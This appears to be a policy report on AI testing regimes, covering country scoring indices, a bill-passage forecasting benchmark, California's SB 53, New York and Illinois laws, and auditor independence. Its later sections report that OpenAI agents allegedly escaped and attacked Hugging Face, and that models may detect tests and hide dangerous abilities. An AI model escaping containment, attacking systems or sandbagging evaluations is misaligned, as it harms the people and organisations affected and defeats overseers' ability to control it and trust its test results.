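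The scores cover 25 criteria in five equally weighted categories. The criteria within each category count equally, as do the sub-criteria within each criterion. Prabhakar and colleagues give one worked example, in which South Korea's AI Basic Act would score 5 on legal force and Singapore's governance framework for companies would score 2.

This difference has little effect on the total. Legal force is one of at least four sub-criteria under enforceability, which is one of six criteria in its category, so its weight is at most 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4, or 1/120. The three-point gap between South Korea and Singapore therefore changes the total by no more than 0.025 on the five-point scale. A binding law would probably raise other marks as well, such as those for sanctions. Even so, readers can tell whether a country requires tests from its legal force score, but not from its total.

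Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet published full country scores. They say several people should first score the same countries independently, to show how much the scores depend on the scorer. Their method also assesses only what is written down, so a well-drafted law that nobody enforces could outscore an effective institute that publishes few rules.

The World Internet Conference published results for its 24 countries only by topic, and declined to add them up or rank the countries. It put each country in one of five tiers, from S down to D, on each of 22 indicators, with a cutoff of August 2026. To reach the top tier for laws, a country must have passed them, and an authority must have issued a penalty, ban or similar decision against a specific AI product. Countries reached one of the top two tiers in 51% of assessments of institutions and 34% of assessments of technical safety and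 evaluation. Only six of the 24 did so for reporting incidents and near misses.

When researchers found no evidence of an arrangement, they recorded a "No", so secretive governments may look less prepared than they are. They also credited France, Germany and Italy with the EU's regulations. This is legally correct, but it means that three of the 24 countries share much of their evidence and are not fully independent cases, a difficulty known as Galton's problem.

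*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a narrower tool, which estimates how strongly a policy text stresses each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. It would help a legislator see that a bill presented as a safety measure is mostly about industry, which might be a fair reading of South Korea's Act. It does not assess whether the policy would work or be adopted.

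### Predicting which proposals pass

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing explanations of adoption on a large sample in *GPS-BENCH*. They collected 1,233 laws, bills and other AI policy documents, and asked language models to predict, among other things, whether each measure would pass. They used measures from before 2024 as examples and tested the predictions on later ones. Their main model for the test finished training in September 2021, so the results could not have been in its training data.

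Of 558 AI-related bills in six recent US Congresses, 14 became law, so always predicting failure would be right 97% of the time. Le and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of passed measures predicted correctly and the share of failed measures predicted correctly. Always predicting failure would score 0.5, and perfect prediction would score 1.

| What the forecast used | Balanced accuracy |
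|---|---|
| The text of the measure | 0.80 |
| The jurisdiction alone | 0.86 |
| The text and dated events that came before it | 0.89 |

A forecast based on a measure's full text did worse than one based only on the measure's origin. Adding earlier events, such as previous rules or political developments, improved the forecast by 0.09. Both results fit the explanations based on institutions and timing better than the idea that proposals are adopted because they are well designed. A simulation in which AI agents played the interested parties scored 0.96, but Le and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because information about the outcomes had probably leaked into the simulation.

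The jurisdiction result may reflect how archives preserve documents more than how governments behave. If one country's documents in the collection are mostly laws in force and another's are mostly failed bills, a forecaster can use the country to predict the outcome. The collection is also heavily biased toward American and English-language documents. Only 71 of the 1,233 are stored in another language, two of them in Korean. Governments can adopt testing without a new law, as Britain did with its institute and Singapore with its pilot.

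A clean forecast is difficult because a bill must be recent enough to be unknown to the model, but nobody can call it a failure until its legislature adjourns. Le and colleagues found only three failed measures that met both conditions, so they recorded 68 predictions about pending measures, which they can check after the present US Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

GPS-Bench doesn't record whether a measure was based on local tests or had the support of eminent scientists, so it cannot yet be used to compare the two. Researchers could add both variables for the 68 pending measures before the outcomes are known. That would avoid the hindsight that biases a comparison of countries, but the result would apply only to one legislature, which rarely passes AI bills.

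## Do voluntary tests become binding, and are binding tests carried out?

A law is neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to get much testing done. Britain's institute has tested most of the leading Western models without a statute, while South Korea has a statute that it will mostly not enforce before 2027. People therefore disagree about whether voluntary testing leads to law or replaces it, and about whether a legal duty to test produces tests that could find a dangerous model.

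### A step towards law or a substitute for it

People who see voluntary testing as a step towards law argue that it shows legislators what is feasible. After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which are company policies on identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that when one developer commits to a measure, its rivals find it harder to call the measure impractical.

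The frameworks also gave legislators something to copy. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law on frontier AI. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause analysis of the proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Khan (2026) judged the publication duties the easiest to set up, because companies' existing frameworks and reports could serve as templates. SB 53 already fines large developers up to $1 million for breaking a framework they wrote. CSIS describes this exchange between companies and governments as a "coevolution".

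Critics object that companies then write their own obligations. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or used similar wording, which lets them decline without breaking a commitment. Some had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear reason. The scores measure what companies wrote in 2025, not what they did. Still, a fine for breaking a framework has little effect if the framework requires little of the company.

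A law might also make testing worse. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that organisations tend to do the minimum when they do an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, worries about companies that test for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

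Both could be right about different companies. A legal duty would make a reluctant developer do something, while a developer that already gives outsiders generous access might cut back to what the law requires. If so, legislators would do best to set a firm minimum and leave companies a reason to exceed it.

The national cases show several sequences:

- California made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers after companies had published them voluntarily. This supports the view that voluntary practice leads to law, although legislators dropped annual outside audits.
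- Britain has tested models by agreement since soon after the Bletchley summit, and the government has still not introduced its promised bill. This supports the view that voluntary testing replaces law.
- The US government extended its testing agreements from two developers to five in 2026, while Congress passed none of the bills on compulsory testing. So far this also looks like replacement.
- Australia published a voluntary standard alongside its proposed duties in 2024, then let the duties drop. It returned to them only after the Medicare breach, which again fits replacement better.
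- The EU and China imposed duties first, then issued a voluntary code and a recommended standard that explain how to meet them. This supports neither side.
- Singapore turned its pilot into a standing voluntary programme and is studying stronger safeguards, so its case is undecided.

Only California turned voluntary practice fairly directly into law, and no government on the list has done the same for outside testing of unreleased models. Australia acted after an accident showed the weakness of relying on companies' goodwill. A dispute over access exposed a similar weakness in Britain but did not lead to a bill.

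### Carrying out SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide for officials, shows that much about how the state will check developers' claims is unsettled. California still has to decide how detailed developers' frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports, and the guide also treats the choice of which companies to cover as open. The guide concludes that the state must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

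Enforcement is uncertain too. Stelling and colleagues found it legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

An egregious case came within a year, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older laws, on unfair competition and nuisance. The complaint describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days, and alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in earlier weeks that its agents were escaping. OpenAI replied that the suit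 singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

Bonta's office served a subpoena in September, but said in November that it still did not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Officials were struggling to get the facts from the company even in a state with a frontier AI law and after a publicly known attack.

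The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its models during experiments. Outside testers often do the same. A law that requires more such tests without rules on containing the models could therefore give them more opportunities to escape. The British institute had to pause its riskiest tests because of this risk.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. Like SB 53, they rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws differ most over who checks what the companies publish.

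| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Annual outside audits | Dropped before the bill passed | Not required | Required from 2028 |
| State's own testing | No programme under the Act | A new university centre | No programme reported |

A new state office, DIGIT, will enforce New York's RAISE Act. Large developers must register with the state and report critical incidents within 72 hours. They face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The office was still taking shape a few months before the law's start date, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

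On 10 November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul also launched what she presented as the country's first state-run AI testing programme, at Binghamton University. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computing power from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private funders. The researchers can study only what companies make public, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. They could test a chatbot after its release, but they could not have examined one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, because it had never been released.

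Illinois takes the opposite approach. Large developers there will need an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the state laws. These audits check whether a company met its obligations, so an auditor could confirm that a developer ran every biological weapons test it promised in its framework without establishing that those tests would catch a dangerous model. Khan raises a similar objection to OpenAI's federal proposal, under which the auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework but not whether its public report was complete.

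New York's testers will therefore have public funding but little access. Illinois' auditors may have more access, but the companies they audit will probably choose and pay them.

### Too few evaluators, and who pays them

Khan found in June 2026 that there was no real pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI. Audits need specialists in fields ranging from cybersecurity and privacy to mental health, and O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues think auditors should examine a company's internal incentives as well as its models. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, four months before California's deadline for publishing its criteria for recognising qualified auditors.

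The people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them, or later go to work there. By the time the Carnegie guide came out, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead California's 2025 expert report, had moved to Anthropic, one adviser on the guide had moved to OpenAI, and another of its writers had joined the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves aren't improper, but they show how small the field is. Khan considers such moves nearly unavoidable and recommends cooling-off periods and rules that keep evaluators off cases involving their former employers.

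Payment creates a more direct conflict. Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

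Evaluators can depend on a company even when they are trying to hold it to account, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. It also relied on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A public body that ran an investigation of this size twice a year at each of the five or so frontier developers would use about $4 million of computing, two-fifths of the American testing centre's annual budget.

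### What testers cannot yet measure or publish

Even a well-staffed agency needs test methods. Khan found no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human help. Testers have more practice assessing risks from hacking and from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but have not agreed on standard methods for those either. Vague terms could also delay enforcement. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and four years later officials had not settled which incidents count.

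OpenAI proposes that the government develop the missing methods with the developers, partly from the companies' own measurements. Khan worries that whoever designs the measure of self-improvement decides what counts as dangerous, even if a public agency formally writes it.

California's November recommendations avoid part of this difficulty by relying on computing power, which a government can measure more easily than self-improvement. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could cap it. But a company with more efficient software could make faster progress under the same cap, so the limit would need frequent revision.

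Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and Stelling and colleagues warn that models might hide dangerous abilities. This weakens any rule that relies on test results.

A test may also be compulsory without giving the government power to block a release. Under OpenAI's proposal, the government would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block one. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, as under the proposed American AI Security Act. If the agency could finish four evaluations in a quarter and developers submitted six models, two could reach the public unexamined, and that number would rise with more submissions. Khan suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead of automatically permitting release, or increasing its funding in step with the number of models.

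Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know whether any of this is working. The California Legislature exempted incident reports and companies' assessments of their internally used models from the state's public records law. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker. Khan proposes that companies publish a redacted report and give the full one to a regulator, which can check whether the redactions are justified. California's recommendations similarly call for independent auditors to give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

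### Accreditation, pooled fees and embedded evaluators

California has gone furthest with accreditation, through two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws must register from January 2029. Registered auditors may not assess their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity. Under SB 813, auditors who demonstrate expertise can apply for a higher status as independent verification organisations and must report every year on funding that affects their independence.

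Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A company that commissions one may gain some protection in a lawsuit, because the audit counts as relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case.

Accreditation should keep out incompetent firms and those with the plainest conflicts of interest. But it can't certify skill in a test that nobody has invented, and companies would still pay the auditors who assess them. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms, but accountants have long-established rules for what a company must count and how, while AI auditors have no comparable rules for assessing loss of control.

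Pooled fees deal with the payment problem by having companies and governments pay into a common fund, which would pay the evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, supports the idea because bond sellers could in effect shop around for the credit ratings they wanted before the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic has also endorsed it. A fund would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator with money, but the developer could still reward it with access, which evaluators also need. Pooling therefore works best if someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator and the developer has to cooperate.

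The experts Newsom consulted in autumn 2026 suggested that state officials consider assigning auditors to companies. Khan thinks the government might do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. This would avoid private fees, but the government would have to compete with the companies' salaries for the same specialists.

Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies, as an Australian parliamentary committee has also proposed. In September Newsom asked his experts to study the idea for California. If the complaint against OpenAI is accurate about the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, embedded evaluators might have noticed the escaping agents before Hugging Face did.

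Evaluators who spend months beside a company's engineers may come to share their assumptions. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that addresses part of this risk. They want companies to admit several evaluation groups, give each the same access as the company's own safety staff, and let the evaluators decide what they publish. Rival groups could then catch each other's omissions, but this would need many more people. Placing ten evaluators at each of five developers would take 50 specialists, almost half as many as the British institute's technical staff.

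California's November recommendations combine several of these remedies. The state would set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would also license auditors and could revoke the licences of those who lose their independence.

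None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California can act faster than Congress because the governor and legislature broadly agree. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". His statement, as CalMatters quotes it, does not mention compulsory outside audits.
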